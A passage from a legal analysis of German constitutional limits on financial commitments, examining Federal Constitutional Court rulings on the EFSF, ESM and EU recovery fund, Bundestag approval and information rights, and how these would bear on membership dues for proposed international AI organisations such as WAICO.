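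The three dissenters, all from the Eurosceptic Finns Party, thought it was. They expected Spain's difficulties to trigger the emergency procedure soon, and they warned that a simple majority could bind future parliaments. The disagreement continued after the crisis. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Finnish Constitutional Law Committee adopts ultra vires review of secondary*, the parties in a later Finnish government disagreed about whether planned changes to the ESM would breach the country's budgetary sovereignty.

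In Ireland, Thomas Pringle argued that the treaty diminished Irish sovereignty and that the government could not ratify it without a referendum. The statute let the finance minister contribute up to about €11 billion. Decisis' *Effect of failure to ratify treaty referred to Court of Justice* reports that the High Court rejected the constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court let ratification go ahead, and on 31 July 2012 it referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That November, the court held in *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* that euro states may conclude such a treaty.

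The Finnish and Irish disputes show that the German rules are unusual, because in Finland, Ireland and Estonia a larger majority or a popular vote can permit what an ordinary majority cannot. In Finland, a commitment that weighs too heavily on parliament's powers needs two-thirds of the votes. In Ireland, a treaty that surrenders too much sovereignty needs a referendum. The Estonian judges wrote that a further far-reaching transfer of powers to the EU would need the people's approval.

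German law has no such route once a commitment passes the ultimate limit, because Article 79(3) binds even a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Ordinary voters can also ask the Court to enforce that limit, whereas Estonia, for example, has no individual constitutional complaint. Requiring a parliamentary vote and a known maximum is thus common, but a limit that no majority can lift is uncommon. The practical effect of such a limit depends on how large a commitment would have to be to reach it.

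## How large and how long a commitment may be

No majority in Germany can lift the limit on financial commitments that the Court derives from Article 79(3). The Court has described this limit in several judgments but has never set a sum. It has accepted guarantees worth more than half of an annual federal budget, an even larger share in the ESM, and joint EU debt that Germany will help to repay until 2058.

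### The ultimate limit

The Federal Constitutional Court put the test most clearly in its 2014 judgment on the ESM. It held that commitments could exceed a limit that follows directly from the principle of democracy only if, once they took effect, they left budgetary autonomy "suspended for at least a considerable period of time" rather than merely restricted. The breach would also have to be manifest. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) had used almost the same test when it asked whether autonomy had "effectively failed".

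Each part of the wording excludes many cases. The test applies when a commitment falls due, so a guarantee that nobody ever calls does not breach the limit, however large it is. Nor is it enough for a commitment to restrict the Bundestag's choices. A Bundestag that has to raise taxes or cut programmes to honour a guarantee has less freedom than before, but it still decides whom to tax and what to cut. One very bad year would probably not count, although the Court has never said how long a "considerable period" is. And because the breach must be manifest, a commitment stands if informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the budget would cope.

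The limit may not be enforceable. The judges doubted that it was in 2011, and in 2014 they noted that they had not yet had to decide the question. *Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on joint EU borrowing, left the question open again and pointed to the variety of possible scenarios and interests. The Court has described only what a breach would have to look like if democracy sets such a limit at all.

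### Why there is no figure

The Basic Law sets no numerical limit on guarantees. The Federal Constitutional Court did not set one either in 2011, partly because it considered the legislature "first and foremost democratically appointed for this task". The task is mostly forecasting, and voters can remove members of the Bundestag for a wrong forecast but cannot remove judges.

In 2012 the Court held that the legislature may also assess the consequences of *not* making a commitment. This makes a large commitment easier to defend, because the alternative may be expensive too. At the ESM hearing, the Bundestag and the government said that the fund's risks were manageable and that, without its loans, the entire economic and social system faced serious and unforeseeable consequences. The Court acknowledged that economists disagreed sharply about these assumptions, but accepted them because they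 were not evidently wrong.

It is therefore nearly impossible to challenge a commitment successfully because of its size. The complainant has to show, before anything has gone wrong, that parliament's own estimate is indefensible. Showing that the risk is high, or that many experts would have advised against the commitment, is not enough.

The judges also wrote in 2012 that even a worrying long-term rise in public debt does not in itself impair the legislature's power over fiscal policy in a way that matters constitutionally, though it leaves less room in practice. They promised to protect the openness of the democratic process. Later majorities must be able to reassess the law, and the Court must prevent irreversible legal harm to future generations.

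The size of a commitment has never been decisive on its own, but it affects how much control the Bundestag needs. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the larger a liability is, the more effective parliament's rights to approve, refuse and monitor it must be. Guarantees of €100 million and €100 billion may both be lawful, but the larger one needs much stronger parliamentary control.

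### The sums that passed in 2011 and 2014

In 2011, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted commitments of €170 billion, more than half the federal budget, because the legislature expected to be able to absorb even a complete loss. The total included €147.6 billion in guarantees authorised by the EFSF statute (€123 billion plus a 20% margin) and €22.4 billion for the Greek loans.

The ESM added €190.0248 billion to Germany's earlier commitments. The judges also considered the EFSF, the Greek loans and the risks that Germany carries through the European System of Central Banks and the IMF, but they did not add these up. By then the Bundestag had raised the EFSF guarantees to €211 billion, so the ESM, the EFSF and the Greek loans alone came to about €423 billion on paper, more than the whole 2019 federal budget of €357.1 billion. The Court still found, in 2012 and again in 2014, that the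 legislature was not evidently wrong to expect budgetary autonomy to survive.

These results give little indication of where the limit lies. They do establish that the court adds commitments together, at least if they serve the same purpose, and that the total may exceed a year's federal spending.

### €750 billion of joint EU debt

The ESM borrows against capital that its members have promised, but in the pandemic the EU governments let the EU itself take on debt. Under a decision of 14 December 2020, the European Commission could borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices by the end of 2026 for a recovery programme called Next Generation EU. It could lend up to €360 billion of this to member states and spend the other €390 billion, largely on grants. The EU repays the money it spends from its own budget.

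The EU funds its budget from "own resources", which consist of customs duties, payments linked to value added tax and plastic waste, and contributions based on each country's gross national income. The members agreed a ceiling on what the EU may demand from them. To back the new debt, they raised that ceiling by 0.6% of their national income until the debt is repaid, or until 31 December 2058 at the latest.

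The Bundestag approved the decision by statute on 25 March 2021. Almost 2,300 people joined one constitutional complaint against it, and another complainant filed a separate one. On 26 March the judges ordered the Federal President not to sign the statute for the time being, but on 15 April they refused an injunction. The Commission made the first payments in June 2021, well over a year before the final judgment of 6 December 2022.

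### Paying for members that do not pay

The complainants' main worry about the budget was that Germany might have to cover other countries' shares of the repayment. The decision allows this, within limits. If the EU budget does not have enough money, the Commission must first manage its cash or borrow short-term. As a last resort, it may call cash from the members in proportion to their expected contributions to the EU budget. If a member fails to pay, the Commission may provisionally call the missing amount from the others, again in proportion. The defaulting member still owes its part, and the EU must compensate the others through its budget without delay.

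Suppose the Commission has to call €10 billion. Germany contributes 24% of the EU budget on average, so it pays €2.4 billion. If countries with 40% of the contributions do not pay, €4 billion is missing. The remaining countries account for 60% of contributions, and Germany's share of that is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%, so it advances another €1.6 billion, for a total of €4 billion.

The calls on a member in any one year may not exceed its share of the raised ceiling, which equals 0.6% of its national income. The German government put Germany's limit at about €21.8 billion.

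The Federal Constitutional Court held that this was not the forbidden liability for other states' decisions. It regarded the extra payment as a temporary advance under detailed conditions, for which the Bundestag had taken full responsibility when it passed the statute. The advance may not be so temporary, because a state that cannot meet a call in a crisis may also be unable to settle its debt soon afterwards. Compensation through the EU budget also comes partly out of German contributions. The annual maximum is the firmer protection, because it applies whether or not the defaulting members ever pay.

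### Per year or in total

The parties and experts calculated how much Germany would have to pay each year if every other member defaulted. The Bundestag's figure was €21.75 billion. The economists Gabriel Felbermayr and Clemens Fuest calculated €25.4 billion and €28 billion, and the large group of complainants gave figures from €24.84 billion to €32.25 billion. The single complainant's figure, €20.81 billion, was lower than the government's. All the experts considered the scenario highly unrealistic.

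The judges compared a possible burden of €21 billion to €28 billion with the federal budget. That is between 6% and 8% of the 2019 budget, the last before the pandemic, and a smaller share of the budgets in the following years. The Court called such a burden considerable and politically significant, but found that it would not deprive parliament of its power over the budget.

The result depended on measuring the burden by the year. Another economist, Lars Feld, put the total until 2058 at roughly €675.8 billion, more than three times Germany's share in the ESM. The Federal Constitutional Court disregarded the total because the Bundestag adopts budgets annually. This is defensible, since the payments due in a given year are what limit a parliament's freedom in that year. The judges had considered the whole sum in 2011, but the guarantees at issue then could in principle have fallen due within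 a short time.

The yearly measure, however, makes duration much less important. On this reasoning, a burden of 8% of the budget that does not suspend parliament's autonomy in its first year does not do so in its thirtieth either. States could bring almost any total below the limit by spreading the payments over enough decades. The judges admitted that the Bundestag of 2021 had restricted its successors considerably and for many years, but they regarded such commitments as inherent in making laws. They added that democracy generally presupposes that parliament can reverse its decisions, but does not rule out commitments that are hard to undo.

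The decision caps the EU's repayment of the €390 billion at €29.25 billion a year, and Germany's share of that would be about €7 billion. The German government expected slower repayment, which would cost Germany roughly €3.84 billion a year before interest.

The Court considered both the size of a possible loss and its probability. Parliament may more readily accept a risk when the loss is unlikely, but even a small probability matters more as the possible loss grows. In this case the possible loss was large, and the judges considered its probability close to zero.

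### Small commitments that add up

A long series of commitments, each harmless alone, may be the most plausible way to reach the ultimate limit. In 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that commitments can gradually accumulate until the Bundestag is no longer master of its own decisions. It then had to decide whether Germany was near that point.

A representative of the Federal Court of Audit, which examines the government's accounts, testified that the federal budget was effectively "paralysed", with only about 10% of the money still free to use. Nobody could verify the combined risk from the EFSF, the ESM, the recovery programme and a further EU scheme for supporting short-time work. The judges conceded that the Bundestag's financial room had shrunk significantly, but they did not find it evident that it had given up its budgetary powers.

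That conclusion is easier to accept once one separates spending under German statutes from debts under a treaty. The Bundestag can amend the statutes, however painful that would be, but it cannot change a treaty debt on its own. A shortage of free money therefore does not prove that it has lost its autonomy. It is harder to accept that the Court could approve another large liability without a reliable total of the risk already accumulated. Without that total, nobody can show that the risk has become manifestly too large, so the uncertainty works in the government's favour.

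The judges required the Bundestag to keep monitoring how the EU spends the money and how the liability risks develop, and to act at once if new information casts doubt on the original forecast. They did not say what the Bundestag could do about debt the EU has already incurred.

### Purpose, amount and time

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the EU's recovery programme mainly because the programme had limits. These mattered both to the burden on the German budget and to whether the EU could borrow at all. The EU treaties contain no specific power to borrow, but they say that own resources must finance the budget "without prejudice to other revenue". The judges thought that loans might count as other revenue if the members' decision expressly authorised them, reserved the money for tasks within the EU's powers and limited both the amount and the duration. The loans must also not exceed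 the own resources, and the EU could not borrow to finance its general budget.

The purpose was the weakest of these boundaries. The governments relied on an emergency clause, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the money was supposed to deal with the consequences of the pandemic. Yet the rules assigned at least 37% of it to climate goals and 20% to digitalisation. *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, adds that €77.5 billion, just over a tenth, went to existing programmes unrelated to the pandemic. The judges found the legal basis doubtful but not manifestly wrong.

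The Court reached the same result on the amount. For 2021 and 2022, the authorised borrowing was more than twice the EU's planned budget for each year. From 2021 to 2027, however, the €750 billion was below the budget of €1,074.3 billion, and the Court considered it tenable to use the longer period. It measured the EU's borrowing over seven years and the German burden over one, in each case choosing the period that favoured the scheme. The two questions arise under different laws, so the Court could use different periods without contradicting itself, but the result depends heavily on which period is used.

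The time limit was clearer, since no new net borrowing may take place after 2026. For the EU to borrow more under the programme, the member governments would have to agree unanimously and the Bundestag would have to approve the change by statute. This need for fresh consent did much to protect the German budget. Together with the fixed purpose and amount, it allowed the judges to find that the programme was not a permanent mechanism and that parliament kept enough influence.

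The Federal Constitutional Court also noted that the rules from the Greek, EFSF and ESM cases do not apply directly to the EU's own resources. For those resources, the Bundestag approves the overall system and supervises the government's votes in Brussels. When the EU raises money for a special purpose outside its general budget, the European Parliament has less say and the Bundestag's responsibility grows. An international AI body would have no European Parliament overseeing it, so a German court would be more likely to start from the stricter rules for the rescue funds, though this is an inference.

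### Müller's dissent and permanent borrowing

The judges decided by six votes to one, with Peter Müller dissenting. He questioned the EU's power to borrow, not Germany's ability to pay. He wrote that the majority had listed several serious doubts but then stopped at the finding that a breach was not manifest. In his view, the Court should at least have asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the treaties.

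The majority thought a referral to the European Court of Justice unnecessary because it saw no reason to expect that court to read the EU's powers more narrowly. Müller replied that no case law supported that prediction. He also feared that in later cases the EU institutions' capable lawyers would nearly always find an argument that is not manifestly untenable. If such an argument is enough, the German review of EU powers loses most of its effect.

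Müller's second concern was that the borrowing could become permanent. He said it had become a "second pillar" of EU finance, equal to 67% of the ordinary seven-year budget, and that a time limit on one programme does not stop the EU from starting another. He added that temporary instruments created in a crisis often become permanent. He pointed to the German finance minister, who had told the Bundestag that the programme was "a necessary and overdue step" towards a fiscal union. At the hearing, a state secretary from the finance ministry distanced the government from that remark.

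Few of those involved claimed that the EU may already borrow permanently. A Commission representative told the Court that regular debt financing would require a treaty change. Most German-language scholars agree that the treaties restrict borrowing. Some think they ban it completely, others that they ban only loans for the general budget. The disagreement is about whether a series of temporary programmes amounts to permanent borrowing. Müller thought the majority's criteria would allow such a series, and Lucke, the main complainant, expected more joint debt.

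The prediction is reasonable as a matter of EU law, because a fixed purpose and an end date are easy to write into each new programme. It matters less for the Bundestag's budget rights, since parliament would have to approve every programme that needs a new decision on own resources. Approved debts could together still reach the ultimate limit, but the liability would not be automatic.

### What AI bodies would cost

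The costs proposed for international AI bodies are much smaller than the sums in these cases. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl 2024) uses the budgets of 20 existing international organisations to estimate the yearly cost of AI organisations with similar functions. These budgets range from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research, to the $3 billion that members pay for the International Space Station.

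The table compares Curl's estimates with the German commitments. The last column uses the 2019 federal budget of €357.1 billion, the smallest that the Court cited in 2022. For the AI bodies, that column shows what Germany would pay if it bore the entire cost, counting a dollar as a euro.

| Commitment | Amount | Share of the 2019 federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Greek loans and EFSF, German maximum (2011) | about €170 billion in total | 48% |
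| ESM, German maximum (2012 and 2014) | €190.0248 billion in total | 53% |
| EU recovery programme, German worst case (2022) | €21–28 billion a year | 6–8% |
| EU recovery programme, expected German repayments | €3.84–7 billion a year | 1–2% |
| AI body for scientific assessment | $5–50 million a year | up to 0.01% |
| AI body for political coordination | $50–500 million a year | up to 0.14% |
| AI body for enforcing standards | $50–500 million a year | up to 0.14% |
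| AI body for managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion a year | up to 0.28% |
| Joint AI research | $1–10 billion a year | up to 2.8% |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion a year | up to 2.8% |

The amounts in the first two rows were a larger share of the budgets at the time, which were smaller than today's. The AI figures are rough because they date from October 2024 and are based on organisations that do other work. Curl expects an AI assessment body to cost more than its climate counterpart because it would have to update its reports more often and could hardly rely on unpaid experts.

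The estimate for joint research is the most uncertain. An American plan to give researchers access to computing power would cost $2.6 billion over six years, whereas large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions on data centres. The cost of a project that tried to keep up with them would soon exceed Curl's range. Some proposals for AI organisations already call for more than $100 billion in total.

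Even that sum would be far from the ultimate limit. If Germany paid 24% of $100 billion, the same share it pays on average of the EU budget, it would contribute about €24 billion at the same rough exchange rate. Over five years, this comes to €4.8 billion a year, which lies between the two estimates for Germany's regular repayments under the recovery programme, to which the judges had no constitutional objection. The debt brake or political resistance might stop such a project, and it would add to existing commitments, but its size alone would probably not violate the Basic Law.

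The form of a commitment is more likely to be an obstacle than its size. According to the Bundestag's analysis of the 2011 judgment, the Court set no maximum figure for guarantees but clearly ruled out permanent treaty mechanisms that amount to liability for other states' decisions. None of the rulings deals with AI, so their consequences for an AI body can only be inferred. A computing project that costs Germany exactly €1 billion a year for ten years, under a treaty the Bundestag has approved, should pass easily. If a project instead started at €20 million a year but obliged its members to pay for whatever computing capacity a majority of them later considered necessary, the Bundestag could not know how much it had committed for the tenth year and would have no vote on the amount.

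It is less clear whether the Court would object to every open-ended duty, however small. The ban concerns burdens that parliament cannot calculate, and a body that only writes scientific reports is unlikely to cost enough to matter to the federal budget. The risk is greater for joint research and benefit-sharing, where costs could grow quickly. A cap in the treaty, or a further Bundestag vote before each increase, would remove most of that risk.

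## Whether parliamentary approval gives real control

The Court allowed Germany to commit very large sums as long as the Bundestag approves them, so its position depends on whether that approval gives real control. In a parliamentary system, the majority that votes on a rescue belongs to the same parties as the ministers who negotiated it, and it may check them or simply agree. In 2012, lawmakers and judges settled who has to vote and what members must know beforehand. Political scientists have studied whether these rules changed the government's decisions.

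### Who has to approve what

The Bundestag's *Act on Financial Participation in the European Stability Mechanism* (2012), usually called the ESM Financing Act, divides decisions among the full chamber, the budget committee and a small special panel.

| Decision in the ESM | Role of the Bundestag |
|---|---|
| Whether to help a member; the loan agreement and its reform conditions; changes to the capital or the maximum lending volume | The full chamber must approve beforehand |
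| Extra instruments within a programme's existing total; significant changes to its terms; general capital calls; guidelines for lending, borrowing and investment | The budget committee must approve beforehand |
| Payment of each instalment of an approved loan | The budget committee may give an opinion, which the government must consider |
| Buying a member's bonds from investors who already hold them (the secondary market), if the plan must stay secret | The special panel may approve in place of the chamber or the committee |

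The German representative must vote no without prior approval, whether the decision falls to the committee or the chamber. The chamber can take over any of the committee's decisions by simple majority. A minority on the committee has a weaker right. A quarter of its members, with the support of at least two parliamentary groups, can require the German governor to report to them.

Parliament has the least say over instalments. The lenders judge whether the borrower has kept its promises, and the committee can only comment. The committee regains its power to refuse if the government wants to change the loan's terms significantly.

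The Bundestag's instructions bind Germany's representative in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) under German law. The ESM treaty does not make a member's vote depend on its parliament's consent, so a vote cast against instructions would probably still count. The Bundestag would then have to hold the finance minister, who is Germany's ESM governor, responsible at home. A bill the Bundestag considered in 2021 adapts its approval rights to the reformed ESM treaty, which Italy has not ratified.

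### Nine members in place of 620

The special panel originally had much broader powers. In October 2011 the Bundestag amended the EFSF statute so that nine members of the budget committee could decide for the whole chamber in particularly urgent or confidential cases. The statute presumed urgency or confidentiality for precautionary credit lines, loans to rescue banks and bond purchases on the secondary market. For other measures, the government could claim urgency or confidentiality. A majority of the nine could reject the claim, but the opposition alone could not. The full chamber kept a few decisions, including changes to the fund's framework agreement and most first requests for help.

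Two members of the Bundestag who did not sit on the panel sued the Bundestag in a dispute between state organs. The government, which supported the Bundestag, argued that the panel strengthened parliament. Under the 2010 statute, the government could give an urgent guarantee first and explain it afterwards, but now nine members had to agree beforehand. The government also warned that markets could move within a day and that 41 committee members, let alone the full Bundestag of 620, could hardly keep a secret.

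In a unanimous decision on 28 February 2012, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled largely in favour of the two members. Article 38 gives every member equal status as a representative of the whole people, including the rights to speak, ask questions, receive information and vote. The statute took these rights away from 611 of the 620 members in a central part of budget policy. The judges held that parliament may organise its own work but may exclude members from a decision only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and only as far as absolutely necessary.

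The judges rejected the argument from urgency on practical grounds. The nine-member panel had no substitutes, so a few absences could have left it unable to decide. The budget committee had 41 members and 41 substitutes, and needed only 21 people for a quorum. The fund's procedures also required so many preparatory steps that the judges could not identify any measure too urgent for the full chamber.

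The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the argument from secrecy only for purchases on the secondary market, so the panel could decide on nothing else. Members already commit an offence if they break the rules on classified documents, but these rules protect the content of a discussion and cannot hide the fact that parliament is meeting. The finance minister convinced the court that a secondary-market purchase would fail if investors learned that someone was planning it. A state that wants a credit line has to apply for one, and usually cannot hide this. A bank rescue through the fund was possible only after two earlier attempts to raise capital had failed, so it was hardly secret either.

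Even for these, the judges set two conditions. The panel must reflect the strength of each parliamentary group. The original selection had not done this, because it gave the Christian Democrats three seats instead of four and the Liberals two instead of one. The government must also tell the whole Bundestag what the panel decided, and why it met in secret, as soon as the need for secrecy ends. The ESM Financing Act adopted these conditions and added substitute members.

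The case shows that a parliament can give away its control. All the parliamentary groups had nominated members for the panel, and the chamber had elected them unanimously. The only obstacle to the panel was the rights of individual members. The ruling did not settle whether the Bundestag may generally let committees decide in its place, and it accepted the budget committee's established role.

### What members knew, and when

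A parliamentary vote gives little control if members first see the text after negotiations end. This nearly happened with the ESM treaty. On 17 January 2011 the Bundestag asked the finance ministry for documents on the planned fund, and the ministry promised to send them once they were available. By 21 February the government had a European Commission text on the fund's design. The Bundestag had asked for the Commission's papers on 17 February, but the ministry replied that it only had to report orally on meetings of the euro-area finance ministers.

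A draft treaty followed on 6 April. The government did not pass it on to the Bundestag, which obtained it informally. At a budget committee meeting on 13 April, a member objected that parliament would be consulted too late. The finance minister did not respond, but he said at the same meeting that a mechanism becomes less effective if too many people take part in it. In May the Bundestag's EU committee complained that members had to get drafts from Austria, where the government had already given them to its own parliament. The ministry finally sent an English draft on 17 May and a German translation the next day.

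In a case brought by the Green parliamentary group, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held on 19 June 2012 that the government had violated Article 23(2) of the Basic Law, which requires it to inform the Bundestag about EU matters comprehensively and as early as possible. The government had argued that the ESM was a treaty between states and not an EU project, but the court held that such a treaty counts as an EU matter if it supplements EU law or is particularly close to it. The ESM met this test because it gave tasks to the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice, and the governments were changing an EU treaty to support it.

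The judges also found a violation over the Euro Plus Pact, an agreement to coordinate economic policy. The chancellor and the French president had presented the idea to other leaders over lunch on 4 February 2011. The Bundestag received the official draft on the morning of 11 March, and the leaders agreed on it the same day.

The Court's press release, *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (2012), sets out when and how the government must inform parliament. Members must receive information early enough to study the matter and state an opinion before the government makes binding declarations to others. The government must normally provide this information in writing, including interim drafts, and must provide more for complex matters and as a decision approaches. It may keep its internal deliberations to itself until it has formed a view, but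 this protection ends once it announces interim results or wants to coordinate a position with other states.

The ruling came too late to help Bundestag members shape the ESM treaty. The governments had signed a first version in July 2011 and a revised one in February 2012, and the Bundestag voted on it ten days after the judgment. The ruling was more useful for later negotiations. However, an international AI agency with no connection to EU law would probably fall outside Article 23(2). This inference suggests that the Bundestag would have a weaker claim to see drafts of that agency's treaty than it had with the ESM.

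### Secrecy inside the fund

Once the ESM existed, its treaty could have kept information from parliament. Article 34 forbids the fund's board members and staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy. Article 32(5) makes the fund's documents inviolable, and Article 35(1) gives board members and staff immunity for their official acts and protects their official papers. Read strictly, these clauses could have let the German finance minister approve a loan and then refuse to answer the Bundestag's questions about it.

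On 12 September 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) read the secrecy clauses more narrowly. The judges thought the clauses were mainly meant to keep information from outsiders, such as investors, and not from parliaments, which have to answer to citizens for the money. But another reading was possible, as with the liability ceiling, so the Court allowed ratification only on the condition that the clauses would not stop the Bundestag and the Bundesrat from being fully informed. The members' joint declaration confirmed that the clauses would not stop any national parliament from being fully informed.

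As a second safeguard, the ESM Financing Act bars the German governor and Germany's other nominated representatives from invoking professional secrecy when the Bundestag, its committees or its members request information. The budget committee must also approve any new ESM rules on secrecy before Germany can vote for them. The government must send the Bundestag a first assessment within seven days of an ESM member state's request for help, and an estimate of the financial consequences before it agrees to a loan.

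Giving parliament more documents does not guarantee that anyone can assess them. Recommendations published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2013), a German foundation, criticised the Bundestag's dependence on a few experts in European policy. They advised the Bundestag to concentrate on the most important matters instead of trying to cover everything, and to create a mixed stability committee for the ESM.

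### How the Bundestag voted

The government comfortably won all three votes below. The figures for 2010 and 2011 come from Kröger and Mair, and those for 2012 come from *Parliamentary supervision of the German government’s European policy strengthens* (2012) by the Polish research institute OSW.

| Date | Subject | Yes | No | Abstentions | No votes from the governing parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
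| 21 May 2010 | EFSF guarantees | 319 | 73 | 195 | 6 |
| 29 September 2011 | Larger EFSF guarantees | 523 | 85 | 3 | 13 |
| 27 February 2012 | Second Greek programme, €130 billion | 496 | 90 | 5 | 17 |

Dissent within the governing parties grew but never came close to stopping a rescue. In February 2012, 203 members would have had to switch from yes to no to defeat the Greek programme. The Social Democrats and Greens supported it, so the government did not need the rebels' votes. But according to OSW, this was the first time Merkel's coalition failed to supply a majority from its own ranks. Seventeen coalition members voted no and three abstained, which was embarrassing for the chancellor.

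Members had ten days between the first EFSF bill and the vote in 2010, just over three weeks for the increase in 2011, and almost five months between the signing of the revised ESM treaty and the vote on it. A study of parliament's activity published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung heads its account of the first phase "quick and without alternative" and calls the negotiations the hour of the executive. It also reports extensive committee work and frequent plenary debates, which show that members were paying attention but don't establish that they changed anything.

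Wimmel (2014), in *Die Mitwirkungsrechte des Bundestages in der Euro-Krise*, compared the Bundestag's legal rights with its political power. In ordinary EU legislation, the government must take account of the Bundestag's opinion but may depart from it for important reasons of foreign or European policy. In the euro crisis, the Bundestag gained a veto. Wimmel found that this veto shifted power only when the government needed a two-thirds majority, and therefore opposition votes, because the government already had a simple majority.

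This result follows partly from the study's design, because Wimmel assumed that the governing parties normally support their ministers and worked out what the new rights meant on that basis. The analysis can show that a legal veto does not necessarily give political power, but it could not detect a minister quietly dropping a demand because the minister's own party disliked it.

### What a two-thirds vote obtained

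The best evidence of influence comes from the ESM vote. In March 2012 the government announced that it would seek two-thirds majorities for the ESM treaty and the fiscal compact. This required 414 of the 620 votes, more than the governing parties had.

Wimmel (2016), in *Verhandeln im Schatten von Vetomacht*, traced the negotiations that followed, using every plenary debate on the crisis from January 2010 to the start of December 2014 and two national newspapers from the same period. Since 2010 the Social Democrats and Greens had called for a tax on financial transactions, so that banks and investors would share the cost of the crisis. From mid-2011 they also demanded investment to help the indebted countries grow. The finance minister had objected that a tax made little sense unless at least the whole EU took part, and until early 2012 he rejected investment programmes as a substitute for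 domestic reforms. Before the vote on 29 June, the two parties won concessions on both demands.

This is real influence, because the government conceded points it had resisted when it did not need opposition votes. But the concessions concerned economic policy and did not reduce Germany's €190 billion share in the ESM or give the Bundestag more control over it. Germany could also only promise to work for a European tax, because other states had to agree to one.

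The study covers an unusual case, because according to Wimmel, Austria was the only other euro state whose government needed opposition votes to ratify the ESM treaty. Debates and newspapers record public demands well but private bargains less reliably. The opposition also lost its leverage quickly, since a simple majority is enough for individual ESM loans and the coalition formed in 2013 had two-thirds of the seats.

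### A ritual or a threat

Those who regard approval as a ritual can point to the unbroken series of yes votes and to Gauweiler's complaint about the finished Cyprus programme. Others reply that a sensible government doesn't propose what it expects to lose. The government would be expected to win every vote under either view, so the results don't show which is right. Better evidence would be a case where the government changed its position because its own members had threatened to refuse approval.

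There are hints that the government anticipated what parliament would accept. On 24 March 2011 Merkel told the Bundestag that the government had secured unanimous decisions on ESM loans and an upper limit on Germany's liability. A month earlier, the EU committee had unanimously demanded early involvement because of the consequences for national budgets. But the government may have wanted a veto and a cap anyway, as most finance ministers would.

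Governments can also anticipate parliament's objections and make them harder to act on. In March 2011 a finance ministry official told the EU committee that the euro finance ministers had agreed to present their decisions on the two funds to the national parliaments as one package instead of "bit by bit". A member who objects to one element of a package has to reject all of it, which makes refusal less likely.

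Another claim is that the need for approval strengthened Germany against other governments. A negotiator who can say that parliament will reject a proposal has a reason to hold out, if the others believe it. According to DW's *Put to a vote*, Merkel was the only euro-area leader who had to obtain parliamentary approval in October 2011. Reuters had expected mainly delay, reporting in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* (Breidthardt, 2011) that the September ruling might make quick rescues harder. *A Re-Parliamentarization of European Politics* (Beichelt, 2014) argues that the Bundestag constrained the government's decisions in Brussels and used the crisis to strengthen its own position. The paper describes only one parliament, so it cannot show what Germany would have obtained without the required votes.

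Comparing euro-area countries might show whether parliamentary approval gives real control, because their parliaments' formal rights over the ESM differ widely. Höing (2015) investigated why these rights differ, but that doesn't explain what effect they have in negotiations. Germany also provides more than a quarter of the fund's capital and can block a loan without its parliament's help, so it is hard to tell which of its successes it owes to the Bundestag.

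The ritual theory therefore describes most individual votes well, but the procedure as a whole does have some effect. The need for approval forces the government to disclose the terms and defend them in public, and it gives the opposition real bargaining power when the government lacks the votes. There is much weaker evidence that approval reduced the sums Germany promised. Members have the best chance of changing a commitment while negotiations are still open, so early access to drafts is at least as important as the final vote.

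## Compulsory membership dues for an international AI agency

For most proposed international AI bodies, governments have not yet begun to negotiate who would pay. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new institutions, and Curl observes that such proposals often neglect funding. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a body led by the United States with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the body's possible work on safety benchmarks and shared warnings, but mentions no budget.

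### The plans that mention money

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), members must pay annual contributions on a scale set by WAICO's Council. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other bodies, as long as this does not distort the organisation's purposes. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

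The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, none in the EU. If all 37 ratify, 25 will form a quorum, and 17 of those 25 could set every member's dues. Germany may never join, but the treaty shows what terms governments write when they set up an AI organisation quickly.

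WAICO will base its scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, and so indirectly on the United Nations scale. The postal union switched to a system based on the UN scale in 2022, according to APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025), a paper from the Asian-Pacific Postal Union. Outside AI, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2026), is preparing a small advisory centre with a budget of about $4.5 million and also intends to derive members' contributions from the UN scale.

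Other plans have no compulsory dues. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the American think tank SCSP, proposes a forum under the G20 without a treaty. Governments would provide most of the money in proportion to their votes, and large AI companies would provide the rest in proportion to their market value. Without a treaty, Germany would probably owe nothing until the Bundestag approved the money, so the euro rulings would hardly matter. The UN's annual meeting on AI also has no dues of its own. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), the UN gave the meeting no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

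In the legal magazine *Lawfare*, Curl argues for compulsory dues so that an AI agency could perform its core functions even if every donor withdrew. The World Health Organization gets more than 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it delayed declaring the coronavirus emergency for fear of losing China's. An AI agency would be even more exposed to such pressure, since almost any important decision could upset either the United States or China. Curl would reserve voluntary contributions for peripheral work, such as one-off reports.

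The suspicion about the WHO is hard to prove, and compulsory dues do not remove the leverage of large payers, who can pay late. But a member that stops paying dues builds up a debt, whereas a donor that stops giving owes nothing. This legal obligation makes dues attractive to the agency, but it would also make them difficult for a German court to accept.

### Who sets the dues at the UN and the IAEA

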